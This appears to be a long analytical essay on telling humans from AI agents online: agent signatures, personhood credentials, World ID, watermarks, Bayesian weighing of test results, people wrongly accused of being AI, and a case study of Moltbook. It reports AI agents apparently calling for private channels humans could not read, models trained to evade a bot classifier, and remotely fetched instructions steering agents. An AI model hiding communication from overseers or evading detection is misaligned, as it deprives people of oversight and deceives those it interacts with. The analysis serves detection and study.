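### Manufacturers' records

A manufacturer can number each robot during assembly and log the number with the date, the parts and the buyer. An examiner who finds a number on a robot can ask the manufacturer to look it up. Number plates are easy to move between robots, so the examiner should also check the log against the numbers on the motors and circuit boards, which are harder to move together. A missing number is weak evidence either way, because a human has none and a runaway robot would have removed its own.

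A production log records an agent's origin but doesn't show who controls it now. For 1X's home robot NEO, which an employee in California sometimes operates, the best evidence of control would be a record of who connected to which robot and when. The company could use it to tell a customer whether a person was moving the robot's arm at a given time. Because the company might prefer not to disclose this, a copy held by an outside auditor would be better evidence than the company's word.

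A company that runs a language model may have logs that show whether its model wrote a particular message. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer won't have those logs.

### Signatures from AI agents

AI agents now visit websites on people's behalf, and a site's owner may want to admit some of them and block others. An agent can state its name in each request, but an impostor can state the same name. Web Bot Auth is a method that lets an agent back up its name with a cryptographic signature. It is still a draft, not yet a standard. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

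1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which can sign messages, and a matching public key, which can only check signatures. The operator publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the website and the address of the public key, along with the times when the signature was created and will expire.
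3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the message. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. If a signature covers only the site's name, someone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature to ask for any page on that site until it expires, which should take no more than 24 hours. If someone steals the key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but websites will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the list.

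The signature also doesn't prove that an AI is involved. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, just as a program can log in to a person's account with the right password. In the earlier paper *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a human, a script and an AI agent can all hold the same credential.

Xu and Li propose that websites also generate a new story for each check and ask visitors questions about it, a task that is easy for language models but hard for simple scripts. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using about 1,650 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) on average. This is again a test of behaviour, and a person could pass it by pasting the question into a chatbot.

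*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 AI agents it surveyed, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six others presented themselves as the ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses. If all 30 were equally common and no human ever signed, an unsigned request would have a likelihood ratio of 29 ÷ 30, or 0.97, and would lower the probability that the visitor is an AI agent from 50% to 49%. Meunier and Major go further, holding that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

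A signature doesn't show whether an agent's operator is trustworthy, so someone has to decide which signers to admit. Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter traffic, offers to do this. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that an operator fills in a form, and Cloudflare lists the agent if its signatures are valid and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first four agents listed were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. A website that admits every agent on the list is trusting Cloudflare's judgement as well as the cryptography.

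Signing also makes an agent easy to follow from site to site. Meunier and Major accept this and advise operators to tie keys to a company or role, never to an individual. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative that would let a site limit how many requests agents make without linking any request to a particular sender.

### Credentials for people

For a website that wants only human users, a passport check would reveal far more than necessary. Adler and colleagues therefore propose "personhood credentials", which let people prove they are human without giving their names. The credentials rely on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

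Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before, perhaps using an identity document, a body measurement or vouching by other members. The applicant's device creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys, and the applicant keeps the private key.

To use the credential, the holder gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that they hold a private key matching some key on the list but reveals nothing else. The holder's device also calculates a number from the credential and the website's identity. A forum would receive the same number each time the holder signed up, so it could refuse a second account, while a dating site would receive a different number. Neither site could work out the credential or connect the two accounts, even if they shared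 their data with the issuer.

The credential shows the website that the issuer believed a person was enrolling and that somebody now has that person's key, but not who or what is typing. The holder may have lent, sold or lost the credential, or may have opened an account and handed it to an AI. If a site lets one credential open unlimited accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people sign in and pass the accounts on.

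Suppose 60% of the people on a site hold credentials, and 3% of its AI-run accounts use one that came from a person. A valid credential then has a likelihood ratio of 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05. If an account had a 50% chance of being AI-run, a valid credential would lower that chance to about 5%. If a market in credentials raised the 3% to 30%, the chance would drop only to 33%.

Adler and colleagues reply that the limit of one credential per person keeps the damage small. A fraudster who gives a verified dating profile to an AI has one profile instead of thousands, and can't open another if the site bans it. Stolen credentials lose their value if they expire quickly, and people will probably charge more to sell a credential they can't easily replace. This is a reasonable defence of credentials as a limit on mass deception, but it does little for the person whom that one profile deceives.

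### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. *Personhood credentials*, two of whose three lead authors worked at OpenAI, endorses no particular system. World ID uses a spherical device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises, and Fortune (2025) reports that the scan creates a digital credential based on their unique features.

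In April 2026, the World ID project reported that 18 million people had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. Since 18 million is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, the lack of a World ID is almost no evidence that an account on an open website is artificial.

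A missing World ID badge would be stronger evidence in a group where everyone had enrolled. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. Suppose such a firm had enrolled all its staff, and that real staff could show a badge 98% of the time and impostors 1% of the time. Impostors would then fail to show one 99% of the time and real staff 2% of the time, so a missing badge would have a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of an impostor.

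World ID does not always involve an iris scan. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* ranks three levels of assurance, from a selfie (lowest) to an official document to the Orb's iris scan (highest). Each company chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), so anyone relying on a company's claim that its users are verified humans needs to ask which check those users passed. Even the Orb examines only a living eye, so a replicant could presumably enrol.

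Matt Moynahan, who heads the security company GetReal, objects that World ID verifies people at a single point in time. The project replies that its new version lets a service confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction. Zoom participants, for example, can use a phone camera and an app to match themselves against the encrypted record from the Orb, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. This is much better evidence that a person is in front of the camera, but it still doesn't show whose words the person is speaking, as in the case of the student who repeated a chatbot's replies heard through an earpiece.

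World ID for Agents, which the project announced for banks in October 2026, lets people pass a proof to an AI agent that acts for them. Adler and colleagues recommend this use because it makes a real person answerable for the agent. A bank that receives such a proof knows that a human is behind the request, but also that software is probably making it.

Privacy is the most common objection to iris scans, because nobody can replace an iris after a data leak. Authorities in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have banned the project or taken enforcement action against it. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns of a serious vulnerability if hostile actors gain control of the system. Adler and colleagues answer that issuers can encrypt what they collect, store as little as possible and publish their hardware designs, but concede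 that a published design does not prove a given device has no hidden changes.

An issuer could also secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Websites would have trouble noticing, because the design deliberately prevents them from telling credentials apart. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits and several competing issuers, so that nobody has to depend on a single one. With three issuers, a person could hold three credentials and open three accounts, but Adler and colleagues consider this acceptable.

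Having several issuers would also help people whom one system excludes, such as refugees without documents or people who refuse a scan on principle. Adler and colleagues suggest keeping credentials optional, but they admit that readers may come to discount what people without one write. If that happens, people will have no real choice about getting one.

### Marks in generated media

Developers can also mark what their models produce, and EU law now requires this of many systems. A watermark is a pattern in an image, recording or text that a matching detector can find. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera or an AI tool attaches a record of how a file was made and edited, with a signature that exposes later changes to the record. A developer can also store a short code calculated from each file its model generates, then compare other files' codes with the stored ones.

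All three methods are easy to evade. Adler and colleagues note that some websites strip attached records from images by default to protect users' privacy. An adversary can alter a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark, and someone who runs an open model can sometimes delete the watermarking step from its code. Watermarks also tend to be unreliable in short texts, such as most chat messages. Only 3 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* support watermarks for generated media.

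Suppose that 40% of the AI-made images on a site still have a detectable mark, and that the detector wrongly detects one in 0.1% of other images. Detecting a mark then has a likelihood ratio of 400. Detecting none has a ratio of about 0.6, which would lower a 50% probability that the image is AI-made only to 38%.

Even a reliable mark shows only where a file came from, not who or what controls the account that posted it. Adler and colleagues imagine a woman who uses AI to keep creating accounts that post a real, embarrassing photograph of a man. A detector of AI-made images would not flag the photograph, even though software runs every account.

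## Weighing the evidence and deciding

Most evidence about an agent is too weak to settle the matter alone, so an examiner usually has to combine several pieces. The work goes best in this order:

1. State whether the question concerns the agent's history, its composition or its control.
2. Estimate the base rate.
3. Gather evidence, beginning with whatever an impostor would find hardest to fake.
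4. Turn the base rate into odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence.
5. Stop when the probability passes a threshold, which depends on the cost of each kind of error.

Suppose a discussion forum has 1,000 accounts, software runs 50 of them, and the staff want to suspend those 50. The question is what controls each account, so a person with an invented name and a false life story is not a target. Below, "machines" means the 50 accounts run by software and "people" means the other 950.

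### Estimating the base rate

The staff don't know that 50 of the accounts are machines. They could estimate the number by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, or by using a test whose error rates they know. Suppose a test catches 80% of machines and wrongly flags 20% of people, which is about what the one-minute tasks of Rmus and colleagues allow. It flags 40 machines and 190 people, or 23% of all accounts. It would flag 20% if there were no machines and 80% if every account were a machine. Since 23% is one-twentieth of the way from 20% to 80%, about 5% of the accounts are machines.

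This calculation needs an accurate false alarm rate. If the test really flagged 23% of people, the same 230 flags would fit a forum with no machines.

The base rate also depends on how an account came to the examiner's attention. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied over a million checks that members of the public made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a website that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. People mostly checked ordinary, established accounts. The median account was 1,418 days old at its first check, compared with 728 days for Twitter accounts in general, and 9.6% of checked accounts had automatically generated names, compared with 8.8% of others. Accounts that several people checked independently had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. A single complaint should therefore raise the forum's estimate only a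 little, and several independent complaints should raise it more.

Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies online media, applies the same idea to videos. He demands much stronger proof that a video from an official government account is AI-generated than he does for a random TikTok clip (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

### Collecting and multiplying

An examiner can multiply likelihood ratios in any order and get the same result. It is still better to start with the evidence that is hardest to fake, because it may settle the case at once and because a weak first clue can bias how the examiner interprets the rest. For the forum, the best evidence would be an outside company's log showing that automation software sent the posts, followed by months of posting times, an unannounced task and a conversation. The account's own denial comes last, since a machine instructed to hide what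 it is will nearly always deny being a machine.

Suppose the forum can get no logs and relies on its 80/20 test, followed by a second and a third test of the same quality that make their mistakes independently:

| Accounts | Machines | People | Share that are machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Flagged by two tests | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Flagged by three tests | 26 | 8 | 77% |

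The prior odds are 1 to 19. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 19 after one flag, 16 to 19 after two, and 64 to 19 after three.

A clean result is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, so if one test flags an account and the next clears it, the probability that the account is artificial returns to 5%. An examiner who counts only the flags will eventually misclassify almost any person, since a person who takes five of these tests has a 67% chance of at least one flag.

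### When tests share their mistakes

If the second test flags exactly the accounts the first one flagged, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 17% no matter how many such tests the forum runs.

Errors that the tests only partly share do nearly as much damage. Suppose 95 of the 190 wrongly flagged people have some lasting trait that sets off every test of this kind, while all other errors are independent. Two tests would then both flag 32 machines and about 106 people, so the probability that an agent flagged twice is a machine is 23%, rather than the 46% it would be if all errors were independent. A third flag lowers it to 21%, because the third test clears a fifth of the remaining machines but only about a tenth of the remaining people.

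Machine translation is one cause of such mistakes. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 14 detectors of AI-written text, which were 96% accurate on human writing but only 76% accurate on human writing machine-translated into English. Several detectors may therefore mistake a person who uses machine translation for an AI, all for the same reason.

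The examiner can correct for this by trying the tests together on people known to be human. If the tests were independent, 4% of these people would be flagged by both. If 11% are, as in the example with the lasting trait, the pair's likelihood ratio is 64 ÷ 11, or about 5.8, and the examiner should use that instead of 16. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a record and a task, also makes a shared cause of error less likely.

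The rumour in March 2026 that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died shows how many sources can make the same mistake. Viewers of a video address thought he had six fingers on one hand, concluded that AI had generated the video, and inferred that he was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but Chowdhury reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, still told users that the six fingers showed AI generation. Netanyahu then released a video from a café, where he held up his hands, and another filmed outdoors. Users objected that his coffee stayed still and that his ring vanished in some frames, which were probably effects of video compression. Grok called the café video a deepfake, and X users labelled the outdoor one fake in a Community Note, a correction that users write together.

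All these accusers saw the same compressed frames and repeated one another's claims, so their agreement deserved little more weight than the first viewer's mistaken claim. They also did not count the clean results. Hagin observed that when somebody disproved one anomaly, people moved on to the next.

The evidence that was harder to fake pointed the other way. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, notes that the café posted its own pictures of the visit and that its interior matched a video from September 2025. One university team's analysis of the videos gave mixed results, but three expert teams that examined the café video for WITNESS, a human rights organisation, found it very likely authentic. Netanyahu eventually held a live press conference and told the reporters that they were all witnesses, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Netanyahu Alive?*

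The rumour also confused whether a video was AI-generated with whether Netanyahu was dead. Even if the video had been synthetic, a living politician could have released it.

### When operators know the test

A likelihood ratio reflects how agents behaved when it was measured, and it can become outdated once operators know about the test and prepare for it. Rmus and colleagues tried this by training open models to match the human average on the measures their classifier used, such as how often a player stays with a card deck that has just won. The classifier had detected at least 80% of each commercial model's runs, but it detected only 34% of the trained models' runs on average, and fewer than 10% of the largest trained model's runs.

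If the forum's test declined in the same way, to the average catch rate of 34%, and still flagged 20% of people, it would flag 17 machines and 190 people. The chance that a flagged account was a machine would fall from 17% to 8%. At the worst catch rate, the test would flag about 5 machines and 190 people. Only 2% of flagged accounts would then be machines, and a flag would be evidence that the account belonged to a person. Clean results would also be less reliable, because machines would make up 4% of cleared accounts at the average catch rate, compared with 1.3% before the operators adapted.

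On a task the models had not trained for, the classifier again caught about 80% of runs, so the forum could recover much of its test's power by changing the task.

People can also use a test against someone else. In January 2026 the music site Bandcamp asked users to report music that seemed to be mostly AI-generated, and said it might remove music "on suspicion". Side-Line's *Bandcamp AI ban* (2026) quotes a musician who had experimented with AI vocals, which they labelled, and who blamed malicious reports for their disappearance from the site's search. If rivals can file reports, a report is weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral stranger.

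### What a miss costs

The simplest harm from a miss is lost money, as in the deepfake fraud against Arup. Misses can also damage whole markets. In September 2026 Universal Music Group, a record company, sued DistroKid, a firm that places independent musicians' songs on streaming services. In the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Universal Music Group accuses music distributor of spreading 'AI slop' in lawsuit* (2026), Universal alleges that people pass off mass-produced AI music as human and divert listeners and revenue from real artists. One DistroKid user released 4,562 tracks in a year, about 12 a day. These are one side's allegations, but a rate like that is strong evidence about who or what controls an account.

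Failing to detect an AI can also damage trust. Miraflor (2026), in *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?*, describes a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on TikTok and then learned that an AI had been answering all along.

### People taken for machines

Callers now regularly accuse call centre workers of being AI. Landymore, in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, summarises a 2025 Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express. Callers shout at her to put them through to a human. She coughs or giggles and asks what she could say to prove she is human, but they often yell and hang up, which has left her in tears. One of her colleagues spent 20 minutes answering a customer's questions about his hobbies. Employers make this worse by requiring staff to follow a script word for word, which makes them sound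 like machines.

The distributor TuneCore rejected a song by the Jamaican singer Papa Michigan because its reviewers saw signs of AI. He posted footage of the studio and the musicians and appealed, but then released the album without the song, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). The head of Jamaica's music licensing society told the newspaper that such errors are increasingly common, and that drums exactly on the beat or heavily corrected vocals can set off the detectors. TuneCore also flagged the metal band Zao, which could not get a person to explain why. VICE reports that the company reversed the decision after the band complained in public, which works better for musicians who already have an audience. VICE's *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* reports that detectors have even flagged electronic tracks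 from the 1980s, which must be false alarms because today's music generators did not exist then.

Some groups bear more of these errors than others. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the detector is old, and Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic or rule out that AI wrote some of the posts. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

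In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a student describes having to explain over video to several teachers and school board members how AI detectors work. Other students worry about being accused, though nobody has accused them yet.

A Chinese community of people who commission anime-style drawings has invented its own way to settle accusations of AI use, the *duidu*, or drawing bet. The accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream, and recognised artists and experienced customers vote on whether AI made the disputed one. The losing side often pays two to three times the price of the drawing. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 participants for *But Can You Draw It Live?*. Some accusations appear to have been correct, as when an artist reproduced an AI image's characteristic errors on camera.

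But the procedure makes it hard for an innocent artist to win. Many people treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, although one accuser noted that plenty of artists are socially anxious. Several artists published videos to prove their innocence and only deepened the suspicion. One accused artist learned after losing that finishing the drawing by hand was not enough to win. Another reported cyberbullying to the police. None of the interviewees described a completed case that the artist won, though Shen and colleagues warn that their sample leans towards accusers. If people would reach the same verdict whatever the accused did, the trial would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

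Calling a person or their writing AI can also be a plain insult. Elmas cites Twitter research that found people increasingly call opponents bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. Morgenstern and colleagues asked students in Vermont why somebody in a short dialogue says "this feels very chatgpt", and some took it as a put-down rather than a remark about who wrote the text. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while Wikipedia's editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Both groups seem to have been reacting partly to writing that was out of place in their own setting, which is weak evidence about its author.

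### Where to stop

These costs determine how sure an examiner has to be. Let *M* be the cost of treating a machine as a person, *F* the cost of treating a person as a machine, and *p* the probability that the agent is a machine. Acting against the agent risks a loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving it alone risks a loss of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the forum's staff think that wrongly suspending a person is nine times as bad as leaving a machine alone, the threshold for suspension is 90%. Three flags, at 77%, are not enough, but a fourth independent flag raises the probability to 93%.

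If each machine left alone counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrongly suspended person as 9, doing nothing causes 50 units. Suspending every account with three flags leaves 24 machines and wrongly suspends about 8 people, for roughly 93 units, which is worse than doing nothing. Suspending only after four flags causes about 43.

The threshold depends on the action, not the agent. Asking someone to answer a phone call harms them much less than suspending them. If that harm is a quarter as bad as leaving a machine alone, the threshold is 20%, and two flags are enough. A forum can therefore call the owners of the 70 accounts with two flags and suspend nobody until it has better evidence.

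Bandcamp's rule about removing music on suspicion sets a low threshold for a severe penalty. Side-Line collected complaints from musicians who said Bandcamp had deleted their whole catalogues. Some of them may have used AI, but a musician who did not would lose years of work. A site equally worried about misses could instead hide a disputed release during an appeal, which would lower *F* without raising *M* much.

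### What the verdict settles about moral status

Suppose the forum's staff correctly conclude that a machine is running an account. Whether they could wrong the machine itself depends on its moral status. An agent has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a child's do.

On one view, a being's origin is irrelevant to its moral status. If two beings feel, want and can do the same things, but one was born and the other was made by engineers, a burn hurts both equally. It is hard to see why their different origins should make it less bad to burn one of them. People already reason this way about children conceived in a laboratory.

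Davidson and Millikan give some reason to think that an agent's origin matters, since they thought a person's accidental double would lack thoughts because it had the wrong past. But their argument concerns how a mind depends on its past, so it would apply even to a double that was created by lightning and that nobody made. It would presumably weaken as the double lived among people and acquired a past of its own. Origin may also affect duties, since a maker, like a parent, could have some that strangers don't.

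On the other view, biology matters. Schwitzgebel counts the sceptics Anil Seth and Ned Block, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, among those who emphasise it. If only living things can be conscious, and only conscious things have moral status, then a program has no moral status, however movingly it talks. Because this view depends on what an agent is made of, it gives a replicant, whose brain is living tissue, the same protection as a person.

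So on either view, the fact that an agent was made doesn't show that nobody can wrong it. The two views agree about replicants but disagree about language models and about a copy of a human brain running on a computer. Experts have not settled that disagreement, and Schwitzgebel expects that society will have to choose how to treat such systems before anyone knows the answer. Either choice could do serious harm, since people could deny rights to beings that deserve them or sacrifice human interests for things that feel nothing.

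When the test is inconclusive, the two views give nearly the same advice. An account with two flags still has a 54% chance of belonging to a person, which on the biological view is reason enough not to insult or harass it. Someone who thinks origin and material are irrelevant must also consider the chance that the account can suffer if it is a machine. If that chance is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that somebody could be hurt rises only to 59%.

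The views diverge as the evidence gets stronger. After four flags, the chance that the account belongs to a person is 7%, and on the biological view the staff can stop worrying once that chance is small enough. On the other view, the chance that somebody could be hurt is still about 16%, and most of it would remain even if a fifth and sixth test left no doubt that software was in control. The staff would then have to ask what the software can feel, which none of their tests measured.

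On both views, it is better for staff to take steps they can undo. If they suspend an account but keep its data, they can restore it when a person claims it, and they have not destroyed anything that might matter.

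## People posing as machines on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, where people may read but are not supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and called for private channels that humans could not read. A person gains by passing for a program there, the reverse of most websites, so an examiner has to look for people among the supposed machines.

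### How accounts worked

To join Moltbook, a person first needed an agent, usually OpenClaw, a free program that runs on its owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the steps shown on the site's home page. The owner sent the agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent signed up and returned a claim link, and the owner posted on the social network X to prove ownership.

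The instructions also made the agent return to Moltbook. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), the file instructed the agent to add Moltbook to that checklist and fetch new instructions from the site every 30 minutes. The agent could then read, comment and post without further orders from its owner.

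Agents posted to Moltbook by sending web requests rather than by using a button on the site. Each request included a secret key that identified the account, and anyone with the key could send one by hand. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

On 31 January, Wiz found that the site's database was open to the public, including the keys of every account. Until Moltbook finished closing the gap early the next morning, anyone could post as any agent. Wiz also showed that outsiders could edit existing posts by changing one. The account name on a post from those first days is therefore poor evidence of who sent it. One widely shared post, which called for private spaces for agents, impressed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT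 Technology Review later traced the post to a human pretending to be a bot.

The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents each. This ratio shows that the headline figure was inflated, since anyone could register agents in a loop, but it doesn't show that people typed the posts. Someone with 88 accounts probably runs them with software. Most registered agents seem never to have posted. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 55,932 agents belonging to 18,651 owner accounts posted or commented in the first fourteen days, about three agents per owner.

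Meta bought Moltbook in March, and by October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them linked to a verified owner, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

### Three ways to write a post

The question about a Moltbook post is what controlled it, and there are three main possibilities.

| How the post came about | Who chose the subject | Who chose the words | Best evidence |
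|---|---|---|---|
| A person typed it and sent it with the agent's key | The person | The person | Records showing that the agent's software did not send it |
| A model wrote it on a person's order | The person | The model | The order, in the agent's log |
| A model wrote it on its own schedule | The model, within its instructions | The model | A log showing a heartbeat and no order |

There is no sharp line between the last two. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that owners must have prompted their agents in many different ways, starting from "Post about whatever you want". Moltbook's instruction file also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day.

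*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an industry expert's view that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" on the site. A person did set up every genuine agent, but if setup counts as direction, then no AI system has ever acted on its own. The term would also no longer distinguish an owner who ordered a manifesto from one who left the agent running on a timer unattended.

Every Moltbook account claims to be an AI by joining, so people and programs are equally likely to make the claim. It therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help tell them apart.

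In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that no single post can show whether an agent wrote it unprompted, because an owner could have privately ordered an identical one. They make a partial exception for responses to unforeseen events. If an agent responds faster than a person could write an instruction, it probably acted without one, but a slow response doesn't show whether it was instructed.

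The argument rules out proof from a single post, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally probable. Someone selling a cryptocurrency is more likely to order an advertisement for it than an unprompted agent is to write one, so content can still be evidence. Exame found 651 comments that contained what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, including a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. People seldom type such things by accident, so these comments are strong evidence that a model chose the words, but they don't show who wrote the instructions.

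### One measure, opposite readings

Logs would be the best evidence, but outsiders don't have them, so researchers have used an account's posting times, which anyone can collect. Two studies used the same measure of those times, the coefficient of variation, but drew opposite conclusions from high values.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a list of numbers divided by its mean. If the last five gaps between an account's posts are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the mean is 4 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4, so the standard deviation is √0.4, or about 0.63 hours. The coefficient is 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 0.16. If another account's gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which average 36. The standard deviation is 6 hours and the coefficient is 1.5.

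Li would class the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced, because a heartbeat wakes an agent at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at irregular times. Li took a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human intervention. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

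In April, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active in early March. They classed agents with a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 met that threshold. Li's interpretation would imply that people were prompting most of them. But the typical gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and often under one. The busiest agent had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and it is hard to see how a person could have typed that fast. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that the accounts were automated.

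The measure supported both readings because dividing by the mean removes information about how long the gaps are. If the second account above had posted after gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds, its coefficient would still be 1.5. A person who posts hourly one evening and returns the next day can have the same coefficient as a script that sends a burst of messages and pauses. The agents in the April study were identifiable by the length of their gaps, not by how irregular the gaps were.

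Li used only posts and discarded gaps shorter than a second, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, and 26% of their gaps were shorter than a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues also assumed from the start that every participant was an AI, although they compared the timing with human behaviour and found the two inconsistent.

Some of the disagreement is about wording, since "human manipulation" and "automation" can both describe the same account. Li describes four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li calls this human manipulation because a person presumably launched the scripts, while the April study would call it automation because software sent the comments.

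Taking the length and the regularity of the gaps together gives a more useful guide:

| Gaps between actions | Likely explanation | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, irregular | A script working in bursts | Who launched it and what chose the words |
| Minutes, regular | A script on a timer | The same |
| Hours, regular | A timer | Whether a person wrote the text in advance |
| Hours, irregular | A person, or an agent that often decides not to post | Almost everything |

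In October, Exame found three accounts that posted very regularly, about every three minutes, although Moltbook's public limit was one post every 30 minutes. Exame considers this a strong sign of scheduling, but not evidence that the agents chose what to say.

### How far Li's classification can be trusted

An agent that wakes on a strict schedule may not post every time. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, the number of checks between posts has mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at one check in four would score 0.87 and fall in Li's undecided group, even though no person intervened. Since √(1 − *p*) is never more than 1, skipped posts alone would not place an agent in the human group.

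Posts missing from the data affect the score in the same way as posts an agent skipped. Li describes the study's 226,938 posts as the complete public record, but *Behind the Prompt* reports a total of about 717,500 posts on the site by 8 February. If Li had a random third of the posts, an agent that posted at perfectly regular intervals would score about 0.82.

A more serious problem is that Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in early February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fourteen days, except during the outage, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.02, just inside the human group. An agent on the same schedule for only the seven days around the outage would score 1.33. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention correcting for the outage, so the 54.8% figure is probably too high.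 In three-day windows after the restart, Li classed 47.9% and later 39.3% of active agents as autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the full period. The outage could explain part of that difference, as could the arrival of new agents.

Li uses the same outage to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first. But any of these agents that had also posted before the outage had a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, which would itself tend to make its timing irregular. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite order, explaining the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents resumed before people returned. The order of return is not evidence for the method if either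 order would have confirmed it.

Li also had no accounts independently known to be controlled by a person or by an agent, as the paper acknowledges. Without them, nobody can calculate how much more often irregular timing comes from a person's intervention than from an agent acting alone.

The best-known result is that none of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li searched for the earliest post on each subject and classified its author by timing:

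- The authors of the first posts on consciousness, on "Crustafarianism" (a religion about lobsters and moulting) and on cryptocurrency had irregular timing.
- The author of the first anti-human manifesto fell in the undecided group. Such posts dropped from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, and Li infers that they depended on human effort.
- Timing could not classify the first authors to write about a secret language or to use the phrase "my human". Li attributes the phrase to the site's own instructions.

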